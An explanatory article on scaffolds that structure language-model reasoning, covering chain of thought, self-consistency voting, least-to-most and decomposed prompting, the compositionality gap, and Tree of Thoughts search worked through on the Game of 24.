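# Structured reasoning scaffolds for language models: task decomposition, trees and graphs of thoughts, and the diagnosis of failed steps

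## Model calls, written reasoning and what a scaffold adds

A reasoning scaffold is a program that sends a language model many requests about one problem and arranges the answers, for instance as a list of subtasks, a tree of partial solutions or a graph in which separate results merge. The program controls the order and text of the requests and how the answers are used, but it doesn't change the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) defines a scaffold as any algorithm that can call a fixed model. In practice, a scaffold also keeps a memory between calls and uses earlier answers to choose later requests. "Harness" and "controller" mean much the same thing. The best-known designs date from 2022 and 2023, when language models could write fluent solutions to school mathematics problems but still got many of them wrong.

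### One token at a time

A call sends a prompt to the model and returns generated text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) presents this procedure as a four-line loop that generates a token and appends it until a stopping condition holds.

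The probability of a text x with tokens x[1], …, x[n] is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x[1]) · p(x[2] | x[1]) · … · p(x[n] | x[1], …, x[n−1])

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, so it gives (nearly) the same text on every run. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn.

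Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, write a call as

y ~ p(y | prompt(x))

Here x is the problem, prompt(x) is the problem with instructions and perhaps a few worked examples, y is the text the model outputs, and ~ means "drawn at random from".

### Direct prompting, chain of thought and self-consistency

In one word problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics questions, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip with two stops, one after 20 miles and one 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops, which is 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 miles.

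Direct prompting means asking the model for only the answer. The formula is the same as above, and y is just a number. The model has to get from the question to "25" in the computation it does for one or two tokens, because it can't write down a subtotal first.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. If z stands for that reasoning, the call becomes

[z, y] ~ p(z, y | prompt(x))

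and every token of the answer now depends on the reasoning already on the page. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by putting eight worked examples with their reasoning into the prompt. On GSM8K the success rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled. The gain seems to come from the written steps themselves. When Wei and colleagues had the model print a row of dots instead of reasoning, or give its reasoning only after the answer, the results were about the same as with direct prompting.

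A chain can still lead to a wrong answer. On the problem about Henry's trip, Google's PaLM model, using greedy decoding, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, leaving out the last 15 miles.

Self-consistency samples k chains from the same prompt and returns the most frequent answer:

answer = the y that maximises #{ i : y⁽ⁱ⁾ = y }, for i = 1, …, k

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes two chains that PaLM sampled for the Henry problem. One subtracts both distances from 60, the other places the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracts 20, and both end in 25. If a third chain repeated the mistake and ended in 40, the vote would still return 25, two to one. Voting over 40 chains per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten chains, since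 most of the gain usually comes early. The method needs answers that a program can compare. For arithmetic, their program took the first number after "The answer is".

That makes self-consistency a very small scaffold already: a loop, a parser and a count.

### Inside a call

A typical language model is a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier positions, weighted by relevance. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weighting. Then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts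 the hidden state at the final position into the scores for the next token.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a small model that takes single characters as input, up to 256 at a time, and has four layers with six attention heads each. Each layer produces a vector of 384 numbers for each character, so a full window yields 256 × 4 × 384 = 393,216 numbers of hidden state when the model generates one new character. A program outside the model receives only that new character, but a researcher with access to the hidden state can train a probe, a small classifier that reads some quantity from it, or use activation patching, which copies values from one run into another to test whether they change the output.

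During a call, the model stores some intermediate values so it does not have to recompute every earlier position for each new token. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this key-value caching. The scaffold does not receive these values, so anything the model worked out but did not write down is missing from the next prompt.

### Where the scaffold sits

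The scaffold does its work between calls. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, give the cycle in three lines, where M is the model and x is the current state of the problem:

r ~ M(φ(x))  
a = ψₐ(r)  
x′ = ψₓ(r)

A template φ turns the state into a prompt, and the model returns a response r. The extractor ψₐ pulls out the action or partial answer, and ψₓ pulls out the information needed for the next call. For Henry's trip, a scaffold might first prompt only for the location of the second stop, parse "45" from the reply, and build a new prompt for the distance between mile 20 and mile 45. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) uses "thought" for a step in solving the task, such as an equation, a plan or a sorted list. In most scaffolds a thought is also the unit that the program stores,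 scores and passes on.

A scaffold can decide the order of calls as it runs. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) treats controllers as ordinary Python programs with loops and branches. One of its examples prompts for a solution, a criticism and a revision, and repeats until the criticism reports no error or the rounds run out. Tree of Thoughts, which branches and backtracks among partial solutions, and Graph of Thoughts, which can also merge them, are longer programs of the same kind. A language model can also choose the next call. In *ODSA* (2026), one model call with a running memory issues instructions and never solves anything itself. Fresh calls to the same model write the solutions, and each receives only the problem and its own instruction.

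Loops this simple can help even a strong model, and Gai and colleagues argue that part of the reason is computational. They analyze the problem of deciding whether a path exists between two points in a network of one-way links. The model answers only whether a link runs from one point to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and a list of those still to explore, and searches outward until it finds the target or runs out of points. A model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve every such problem in one call, even with a short chain of thought, assuming a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory, that NL is not contained in TC⁰.

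They also looked for the gap in practice. A scaffold making 85 calls to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 43.6% on competition mathematics. When the same model was trained on records of the scaffold's runs to do the whole job in one pass, it levelled off near 36%. A model of 4 billion parameters closed the gap. The proof and the experiment give a reason why scaffolds can help, but they are a poor guide to how much a leading model would gain, because the proof concerns the worst case and the models are small.

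Memory is another part of the explanation, because a single call can attend to only a limited amount of text. Yang and colleagues prove that a model which hands subproblems to fresh calls, and gets back only their answers, can carry out computations exponentially longer than the text any one call has to hold. This result concerns what such a system could compute in principle, and a given model may still get some subproblems wrong.

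### Reasoning models

Gai and colleagues found that a longer chain of thought can also close the gap. On a modular arithmetic task, a model trained to write out more of the steps itself matched and then outperformed a scaffold built around a model that wrote fewer. By then, commercial developers had already trained models this way at scale.

A reasoning model is trained to write long reasoning, with checking and backtracking, inside a single call. The first to reach a wide public was OpenAI's o1, released in preview on 12 September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison described it as a specialised extension of the older trick of prompting a model to think step by step. The difference is that o1 was trained to reason this way. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for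 good results, taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. Previously, a scaffold had to handle these three tasks.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, with publicly available models and a description of the training. For R1-Zero, the first model in the series, DeepSeek rewarded only correct final answers and a required format, and gave no examples of how to reason. In its responses, the model still verified its work, reflected on it and tried alternatives. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

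Scaffolds still helped. A majority vote raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%, and a vote over 64 samples raised o1's from 74% to 83% on the same competition. But a scaffold's planning overlaps with the model's own. *GVS5H* (2026) tested a coding scaffold that keeps its plans in files between calls. The scaffold helped most when the model could not organise its own work, for example when reasoning was switched off and a single call went straight to writing code. It helped less when the model could plan and stop on its own.

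Reasoning models can also leave less of their reasoning available for a scaffold to inspect. OpenAI chose not to show o1's raw chain of thought and gave users a summary written by the model. A program that called o1 could therefore log only the answer and, at best, a summary of the reasoning, while one that called PaLM in 2022 could log every line of the working.

### Three senses of "black box"

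In all of these designs, the model carries out the step and the program waits for the result. This is fairly described as "treating execution as a black box", but the phrase can mean three things: that the program has access only to text, that it relies on an assumption about how errors are distributed, or that it does not explain why a step fails.

Restricting a scaffold to a model's text is a design choice, and mostly a sensible one. In the formal definition of Yang and colleagues, both the scaffold and the model it calls take in a string and return a string, so the scaffold does not depend on how the model works inside. Yao and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs only a pretrained model and no further training. The agent programs in *InferenceBench* (2026) take the name of the model as a setting, and one of them, OpenCode, ran both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5, which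 come from different companies. Methods that need the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) can be used with fewer models. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) presents a method for reconstructing a model's input from its output, which in its full form works only on models with public weights or in audits by the developers themselves.

Some providers also return the probability of each token, so the boundary is not perfectly sharp. Wang and colleagues weighted the votes by these probabilities, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted count. The model assigned about the same probability to its correct and incorrect chains.

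A scaffold's assumption about errors, however, can be false. Voting helps if wrong answers differ from one another. Wang and colleagues offered that as a hypothesis, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats it as the intuition behind the method. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) give three conditions: errors in separate calls are independent, each call is wrong less than half the time, and calls that err do not converge on the same wrong answer. Under these conditions, five calls with an error rate of 5% each produce a wrong majority only about 0.1% of the time. Other versions of the assumption are weaker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the right answer can still win the vote when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are all different. Meyerson and colleagues require that the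 right answer is likely to appear and that no wrong answer is more likely.

Sampling the calls independently secures only one of these conditions, the independence of the draws. An average error rate of 5% might mean that every step fails one time in twenty, or that one step in twenty fails every time. In the second case, voting leaves the error rate at 5% no matter how many samples are taken. If PaLM's chains for Henry's trip had ended in 40 six times out of ten and in 25 the other four, taking more samples would have made the vote more likely to choose 40, the wrong answer.

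Wang and colleagues report cases in which voting over many chains did not improve accuracy. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words, Google's LaMDA model scored 8.2% with one greedy chain and 8.2% with a vote over 40. The smaller UL2 scored zero both ways, but PaLM improved from 65.8% to 70.8%. A designer with text-only access can still try to reduce errors that several calls share. Meyerson and colleagues discard responses with suspicious features, such as a broken format, because these may signal faulty reasoning and shared errors.

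A voting program can discard 40 because 25 got more votes, but the vote doesn't show why the model answered 40. The model may have missed the clause about the 15 miles or taken the second stop to be the end of the trip, and the written line would be the same in either case. When Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, they called the chain of thought a window on the model's behaviour that helps with debugging, but added that fully characterising the computation behind an answer "remains an open question".

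Reading the text helps somewhat with diagnosis. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA and judged 46% of the chains almost correct, except for a calculation error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step, and 54% badly wrong in understanding or coherence. Henry's 40 would probably count as a missing step. But these categories describe how failures look in the text and leave open what went wrong in the model. Access to the weights doesn't settle that question by itself, because a developer who has all of PaLM's hidden states but uses them only to produce votes knows no more about the 40 than an outsider does.

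## Splitting a task into subtasks

A scaffold can split a problem into smaller ones, as the two prompts for Henry's bicycle trip do. Researchers tested the designs of 2022 and 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which had no training in long reasoning. The scores from those tests are out of date, but later scaffolds split tasks in similar ways, including the one by Meyerson and colleagues, which makes a separate model call for each elementary step.

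### Least-to-most prompting

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) presents a two-stage method meant to help models solve problems harder than the examples in their prompts. First, the program sends the model the problem with worked examples of splitting problems, and the model returns a list of subproblems. The program then sends the subproblems one at a time, followed by the original problem. Each new prompt contains worked examples of solving problems, the earlier subproblems with the model's answers, and the next problem to solve.

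Their best-known result is on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands in a small artificial version of English into sequences of actions. "Look right" means turn right and then look, "around" means do this four times, and "thrice" means repeat the whole sequence three times.

Take the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". It differs by one word from a worked example in the splitting prompt. If the model follows the pattern of the examples, it lists four subproblems, and the program adds the full command as the fifth:

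| Subproblem | Translation |
|---|---|
| look right | `TURN_RIGHT + LOOK` |
| look around right | `(TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) * 4` |
| look around right thrice | `(TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) * 4 * 3` |
| walk twice | `WALK * 2` |
| look around right thrice and walk twice | `(TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) * 4 * 3 + WALK * 2` |

That makes six calls, one for the list and five for the translations. By the last call, the prompt already contains the translations of both halves, so the model only has to join them in the right order. An ordinary script then expands the expression into 26 actions.

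The hardest version of SCAN tests models on commands that require longer action sequences than those in the training set. On it, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 reached 99.7% with least-to-most prompting in 2022, compared with 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 16.7% with plain examples. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same 14 translation examples without the splitting stage, so splitting seems to account for the gain. An older model, code-davinci-001, went from 0% to 60.7%.

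SCAN is an unusually favourable case, though. The 14 examples were meant to cover every construction in the language, so the researchers had more or less written out its grammar, and the commands always split in the same few ways. On GSM8K, a version that split and solved the problem in a single response raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%. It helped on problems that need at least five steps (39.1% to 45.2%) but did slightly worse than a chain of thought on problems that need two. Zhou and colleagues also found that when a person wrote the decomposition, the model could solve almost all of the GSM8K problems it had failed, so the hard part of these problems was finding the right split.

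### Decomposed prompting

In least-to-most prompting, the model has to list all the subproblems before it has solved any of them, and the same model then answers each one. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, dropped both restrictions. A model call named the decomposer writes a small program one line at a time. Each line contains a sub-question and the name of a handler, the component that should answer it. A controller passes the sub-question to the handler, adds the answer to the record and calls the decomposer again for the next line. The finished record has the form

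(f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ)

where each f is a handler, Q its sub-question and A its answer. When the decomposer writes an end marker, the controller returns the last answer, Aₖ.

In one example, the task is to take the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan" and join them with a space. The decomposer first sends the name to a handler that splits text into words. The decomposer's second line contains a "for each" instruction, so the controller sends "Jack" and then "Ryan" to another handler, which returns the first letter of each. A third handler joins J and R.

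All three of these handlers are model calls with their own worked examples, but a handler can also be a search engine, a calculator or other ordinary code. Using code to multiply 4 by 3 would have helped with SCAN, where code-davinci-002 once translated "run around right thrice" into nine repetitions instead of twelve.

Handlers can also split their own tasks. The model text-davinci-002 had trouble finding, say, the fourth letter of a word, so Khot and colleagues had the handler for this task list the letters with their positions and then pick one from the list. A decomposer can also call itself. To reverse a long list, it cuts the list in half, reverses each half in the same way and joins the results in the opposite order. It stops cutting when the lists have about three items, which the model reverses reliably with a chain of thought.

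On the letter-joining task, decomposed prompting beat both chain of thought and least-to-most prompting, even when the competing prompts spelled out the same procedure. The separate calls therefore seem to have contributed something beyond the instructions. In the same paper, adding a step that repaired badly formatted answers from an ordinary chain of thought raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points on two collections of mathematics problems, but very little of that gain can come from better reasoning.

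### Planning inside one response

Plan-and-solve prompting asks for the plan and the solution in the same response. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, started from a common prompt that only asks the model to think step by step, which led to 46 wrong answers in a sample of 100 arithmetic problems. They attributed 27 of these errors to misunderstanding the problem, 12 to missing steps and 7 to wrong calculations.

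"Plan-and-Solve Prompting" tries to reduce missing steps by instructing the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. A second call only extracts the final number. With text-davinci-003, this instruction raised average accuracy on six math datasets from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer instruction, which also asked for the relevant variables and intermediate results, raised it to 76.7%. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with up to eight worked examples did slightly better, at 77.6%.

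Self-ask, which Ofir Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat this until it can answer the original question. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), self-ask beat chain of thought by a few percentage points on three collections of multi-step questions. In its basic form, it runs inside one response. If a search engine answers the follow-up questions instead, a program has to intervene after each one.

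When a model works through a task in a single response, it has the whole problem and all its own working in context. But a program can't correct the plan before the model starts to follow it, or send one subtask to a calculator.

Telling a model to plan may also help little unless it has a good plan. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model eight attempts at each of 354 competition-style problems. It solved 96 at least once with no help, and the same number with a generic instruction to break the problem down. A plan written for the specific problem raised the number to 123, but a plan for a different problem lowered it to 78.

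### The compositionality gap

Someone who knows that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, and that Boyne was born in 1971, can work out the birth year of the book's author. A language model may answer both of the simpler questions correctly and still get the combined one wrong. Press and colleagues measured how often this happens and called the result the compositionality gap:

gap = (questions with every part right but the whole wrong) / (questions with every part right)

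*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022) measures how often a model gets a combined question wrong when it can answer both parts correctly. If a model answers both parts correctly for 80 questions, and the combined question for 60 of those, the gap is 20/80, or 25%. The gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew, because accuracy on single facts rose faster than accuracy on combinations. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) offers a possible explanation. In Llama 2 models, the evidence that a model had internally recalled the first fact became stronger with size, but the evidence that it then used that fact to reach the answer did not.

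Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used essentially the same ratio with newer models, but with bare inputs and outputs instead of full questions. This time the gap shrank with size, from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, though it stopped improving after 70 billion parameters. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. Reasoning may explain that difference, but the two models differ in other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough about either to isolate the cause.

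Later papers use the same or a similar name for other quantities, so their percentages are not comparable:

- Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, chained pairs of GSM8K problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Their gap is S_comp − S₁ × S₂, the accuracy on the pairs minus the product of the two separate accuracies. A model that scores 90% on each set should solve 81% of the pairs, so a score of 70% gives a gap of −11 points.
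- *AgentCoMa* (2025) combines a commonsense step with a mathematical one and reports an average gap of 29%, apparently as a drop in accuracy. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for others.
- *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) turns the ratio round and counts successes, leaving out questions a model could guess. The best models succeeded more than 80% of the time when a country linked the two facts, but only about 5% of the time when a year did.
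- *Composition Collapse* (2026) applies two checks that a model knows the parts before it counts a failure. In one test with the facts supplied in the prompt, only 21.8% of cases passed the sub-question check, and in 88.9% of those the final answer was still wrong.

Wang, Ma and colleagues use the strictest definition, counting a composition failure only if the model can solve each intermediate step on its own but fails the whole problem even with the plan and all the intermediate answers in the prompt. The six models they tested failed this way on 33–48% of the 354 problems. After they removed cases that a model reviewer flagged as grading errors, the range fell to 24–37%.

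These numbers probably overstate how common the failure is. Wang, Ma and colleagues had selected problems that a small Qwen model failed even though it could solve the steps, and they counted a step as solved after one success in eight attempts. Some of their plans also left out a necessary step. They gave a different 8-billion-parameter model all the intermediate answers for 18 cases they had judged to be genuine failures, and it solved 16 of them at least once. On one problem, though, this second model solved both steps separately in all eight attempts but failed the whole problem all eight times when given both answers. The larger gpt-oss-20b, given the same answers, solved it in six of eight attempts.

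A scaffold therefore needs a model call or a piece of code to combine the answers to the subproblems, even when each answer is good.

### When splitting lowers error

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, analyze mathematically when intermediate steps should help. They treat a question as a choice among N answers, exactly one of which is correct. The model has learned from D examples, spread evenly over the answers. The inputs vary along d independent directions, and inputs with the same answer lie in one region.

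Under these assumptions, the error on a choice among m options grows in proportion to

m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d)

Adding options makes the task harder in two ways. Each option has fewer training examples, so a new input tends to lie further from the nearest example with the same answer. The regions for different options also lie closer together, so the model's output has to change more sharply between them. Each effect contributes a factor of m^(1/d).

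Now suppose that a chain of thought replaces the one large choice with n smaller ones, which have m₁, …, mₙ options. If every path leads to a different answer, the numbers of options multiply to N. The chance of going wrong somewhere is at most the sum of the chances of going wrong at each step. Leaving out the factor that both sides share, splitting should lower error when

m₁^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d) < N^(2/d)

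With d = 4, every term is a square root. One choice among 10,000 answers gives √10,000 = 100, while four choices among ten options each give 4 × √10, or about 12.6, so splitting helps a great deal. With only four possible answers, a single choice gives √4 = 2, but two yes-or-no choices give 2 × √2, or about 2.8, so splitting makes things worse.

The best split gives every step the same number of options, e^(d/2), or about 7.4 when d = 4. Splitting more finely than that raises the error again. Fourteen yes-or-no choices can cover 10,000 answers, but their sum is about 20, compared with 12.6 for the four ten-way choices. By the same argument, longer reasoning that reaches the answer by redundant paths should help, up to a certain length, when each original step has many options, and hurt when each step has few.

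Nadgir and colleagues tested this on artificial trees of true-or-false values. A list of numbers in the prompt determined the value at the root, and each branch either copied the value or flipped it. A small model, trained from scratch, had to write the values along the path to a particular leaf, then give the leaf's value. Among trees of the same depth, error was lowest when every level had the same number of branches. They then added redundant levels to the tree. The extra steps raised error when there were few branches per level and lowered it when there were many, as the theory predicts.

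The evidence from existing models is weaker. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors at intermediate reasoning lengths on GSM8K and on a harder mathematics collection. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern on some groups of competition problems, but not clearly on the hardest. Nadgir and colleagues say these experiments do not definitively prove that an optimal length exists. On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting helped on long problems and hurt slightly on two-step ones, which is at least consistent with an optimal length.

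The theory is a limited guide for designing a scaffold. It compares how errors scale but does not predict actual error rates. It also describes one model writing a single chain with all earlier steps in view, and assumes that the model can tell which next steps are plausible and errs only in choosing among them, whereas a scaffold often has to find the steps first.

### Where splitting breaks

A model can list the wrong subproblems. For the SCAN command "run around left twice after jump around right thrice", code-davinci-001 skipped the step "run around left" between "run left" and "run around left twice", and then produced two runs instead of eight. Zhou and colleagues found splitting errors in 7 of 20 sampled failures by this model, but in none of the 13 failures by the stronger code-davinci-002. They also found that prompts that teach splitting transfer poorly between subjects, so examples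 of how to split a mathematics problem don't teach a model to split a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

A scaffold could catch the skipped SCAN subproblem with a rule that each item may add only one word to the item before it. But a programmer who knows the grammar well enough to write such rules could translate the commands without a language model. Word problems rarely have such rules. If the model leaves out the sub-question about Henry's last 15 miles, the program receives a shorter list with no sign that anything is missing.

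Splitting a task can also lose the dependencies between subproblems. In SCAN, "walk around left thrice after walk twice" means that "walk twice" comes first. The model code-davinci-002 translated both halves correctly but joined them in the order they appear in the sentence, as if "after" meant "and". Seven of its 13 errors were of this type. The final output was still a valid sequence of actions, so a format check would not have caught the mistake. A scaffold can detect a dependency error when the dependency is explicit. In decomposed prompting, for example, a controller can reject a line that refers to the third answer before that answer exists, but it can't detect that the decomposer left out a necessary reference.

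A handler that receives only its own sub-question may lack information it needs. Suppose a sub-question is about the position of Henry's second stop but omits that the trip is 60 miles long. The handler might return a message that the length is missing, which a program can detect, or it might assume a length and return a number that the program can read without error. Least-to-most prompting reduces this risk by carrying earlier subproblems and answers forward, but the first subproblem can still omit a fact from the original question.

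Sending all the information to every call can also cause errors. Hosseini and colleagues found that some models could solve a problem on its own but overlooked details in it when a second problem followed it in the prompt. A designer therefore has to weigh the risk of leaving out something the model needs against the risk of distracting it.

Ordinary code can catch an empty list, an unknown handler, an unreadable answer or a recursion that never ends. If the task comes with a test, as programming tasks often do, the scaffold can also detect that the final result is wrong. The test doesn't show whether the fault lies in the split, in one of the answers or in the way the model combined them. Using separate calls doesn't settle this either, even if it makes the written steps more faithful to the model's computation. Wang, Ma and colleagues could separate these cases because they had a reference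 solution and correct answers for the intermediate steps, neither of which is available to a scaffold working on a new problem.

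## Searching a tree of partial solutions

A scaffold that follows a single list of subtasks has no alternative when an early entry is wrong. Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps several partial solutions at once. At each step, the program prompts the model for possible continuations, scores them and continues from those that look most promising.

The idea comes from the early years of artificial intelligence. In 1959, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon published a report on a general problem-solving program, and Newell and Simon later described human problem solving as a search through a space of partial solutions too. The space is a tree in which each node is a partial solution and each branch is an operation that changes it. Most such trees are too large to explore completely, so the searcher needs heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing a branch.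 Engineers wrote the chess computer Deep Blue's heuristics by hand, while the Go program AlphaGo learned its own in training. Yao and colleagues instead ask a language model, in ordinary words, how promising a partial solution is.

### Four design choices

A state in the tree, s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], consists of the problem x and the thoughts written so far. The designer has to decide how large a thought is, how the program obtains new thoughts, how it compares states, and in what order it explores them.

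A thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates, and large enough to judge whether it helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too large to write coherently at once. Yao and colleagues used one equation for an arithmetic puzzle, one word for a crossword and a short plan for a piece of writing. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) points out that text has no natural division into thoughts, so the program has to cut it at a delimiter, a line break or a length limit.

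There are two ways to generate k candidates from a state. The program can draw them independently from the same prompt:

z⁽ʲ⁾ ~ p(z | s), for j = 1, …, k

This suits long thoughts such as plans, because two independent draws are unlikely to coincide. With short thoughts, the model would often return the same equation again, so the program asks for a list in one call:

[z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁾] ~ p_propose(z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁾ | s)

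Here each proposal depends on the ones already on the list, which helps to avoid repeats.

The program can compare states using the model's judgments, though these can be wrong. It can ask the model to value each state separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The prompt is designed to make the model look briefly ahead (5, 5 and 14 can reach 24, because 5 + 5 + 14 = 24) and use common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small). The program can also put several states into one prompt, ask which is the most promising, and repeat the question to collect votes. Yao and colleagues used votes for prose, since it is easier to say which of five plans is best than to score one plan.

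### Breadth-first and depth-first search

The last choice is the search algorithm. Write G(s, k) for the generator, which returns k candidate thoughts from state s, and V for the evaluator. Breadth-first search advances all surviving states by one step at a time:

```
1  S₀ = {x}
2  for t = 1, …, T:
3      S′ₜ = all states [s, z] with s in Sₜ₋₁ and z in G(s, k)
4      Vₜ = V(S′ₜ)
5      Sₜ = the b states in S′ₜ with the highest values
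6  return G(s*, 1), where s* is the best state in the last set
```

Line 1 starts with only the problem. Line 3 extends every surviving state by every candidate thought, line 4 scores the results, and line 5 keeps only the best b. After T rounds, line 6 prompts the model to write the answer from the best remaining state. The breadth of the search, b, limits the computation required, because the number of states would otherwise grow by a factor of k in every round.

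Depth-first search follows one line of thought as far as it can before trying another:

```
DFS(s, t):
1  if t > T: record the output G(s, 1) and return
2  for each new state s′ from G(s, k), most promising first:
3      if V(s′) > v_th: DFS(s′, t + 1)
```

At line 3, the program skips any state that scores at or below the pruning threshold, v_th, along with everything that could have grown from it. When line 2 runs out of candidates, the program returns to the parent state and continues with the next candidate there.

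*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives a simple example of how much backtracking can reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a solution needs n correct steps in a row, and each attempt at a step is right half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. A single chain succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. A program that recognises each dead end and returns to the last good state needs two attempts per step on average, or 2n in total. For ten steps, it needs about 20 attempts, while only one chain in 1,024 would succeed. However, the program has to recognise dead ends immediately, which a language model often can't do.

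### The Game of 24, worked through

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number exactly once, to make 24. The numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, form six pairs. Each pair gives a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients, which makes 36 possible first equations. The second step has 18 options and the third has 6, so there are 3,888 sequences. Ordinary code can check them all almost instantly, so the puzzle is a test of the method and not a practical use for it.

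A thought is one equation, and three equations solve the game. The program gives the model the numbers and asks for possible next steps. Suppose the model lists eight, and the evaluator labels them as follows:

| First equation | Numbers left | Label | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure | yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe | yes |
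| 9 + 13 = 22 | 4, 10, 22 | maybe | no |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | maybe | no |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | impossible | no |
| 4 × 10 = 40 | 9, 13, 40 | impossible | no |
| 9 × 10 = 90 | 4, 13, 90 | impossible | no |

With a breadth of five, the program keeps the first five rows. Two of these are dead ends, but this does no harm as long as at least one of the others can lead to a solution.

In the second round, the program extends all five states. From 4, 4, 10, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and the evaluator can label that "sure". From 6, 9, 13, it might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves the same two numbers. The tree stores these as separate states that take up two of the five places, whereas a graph could merge them. The third round produces 4 × 6 = 24, and a last call writes out the solution, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

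If every state yields eight proposals, the search needs 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 calls to propose equations. These produce 88 candidates, and Yao and colleagues had the model value each one three times, which adds 264 calls. The final answer takes one more, for a total of 276 calls, compared with one for a chain of thought. The actual number depends on how many equations the model lists, and a program can reduce it by requesting all three valuations of a candidate at once. The gap is smaller when measured in generated tokens. Yao and colleagues report about 5,500 per game, roughly as many as 80 chains of thought.

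### Results from 2023

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 relatively hard games, numbers 901 to 1,000 on a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Repeated revision, up to 10 rounds | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
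| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 1 | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 5 | 74% |

Voting over 100 chains barely helped, because the right answer was seldom the most common one. "Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of the 100 attempts is right. This is a realistic measure here because a few lines of code can pick out the correct equation, though it would be unrealistic for an essay. Its 49% success rate is therefore the strongest baseline for comparison with the tree.

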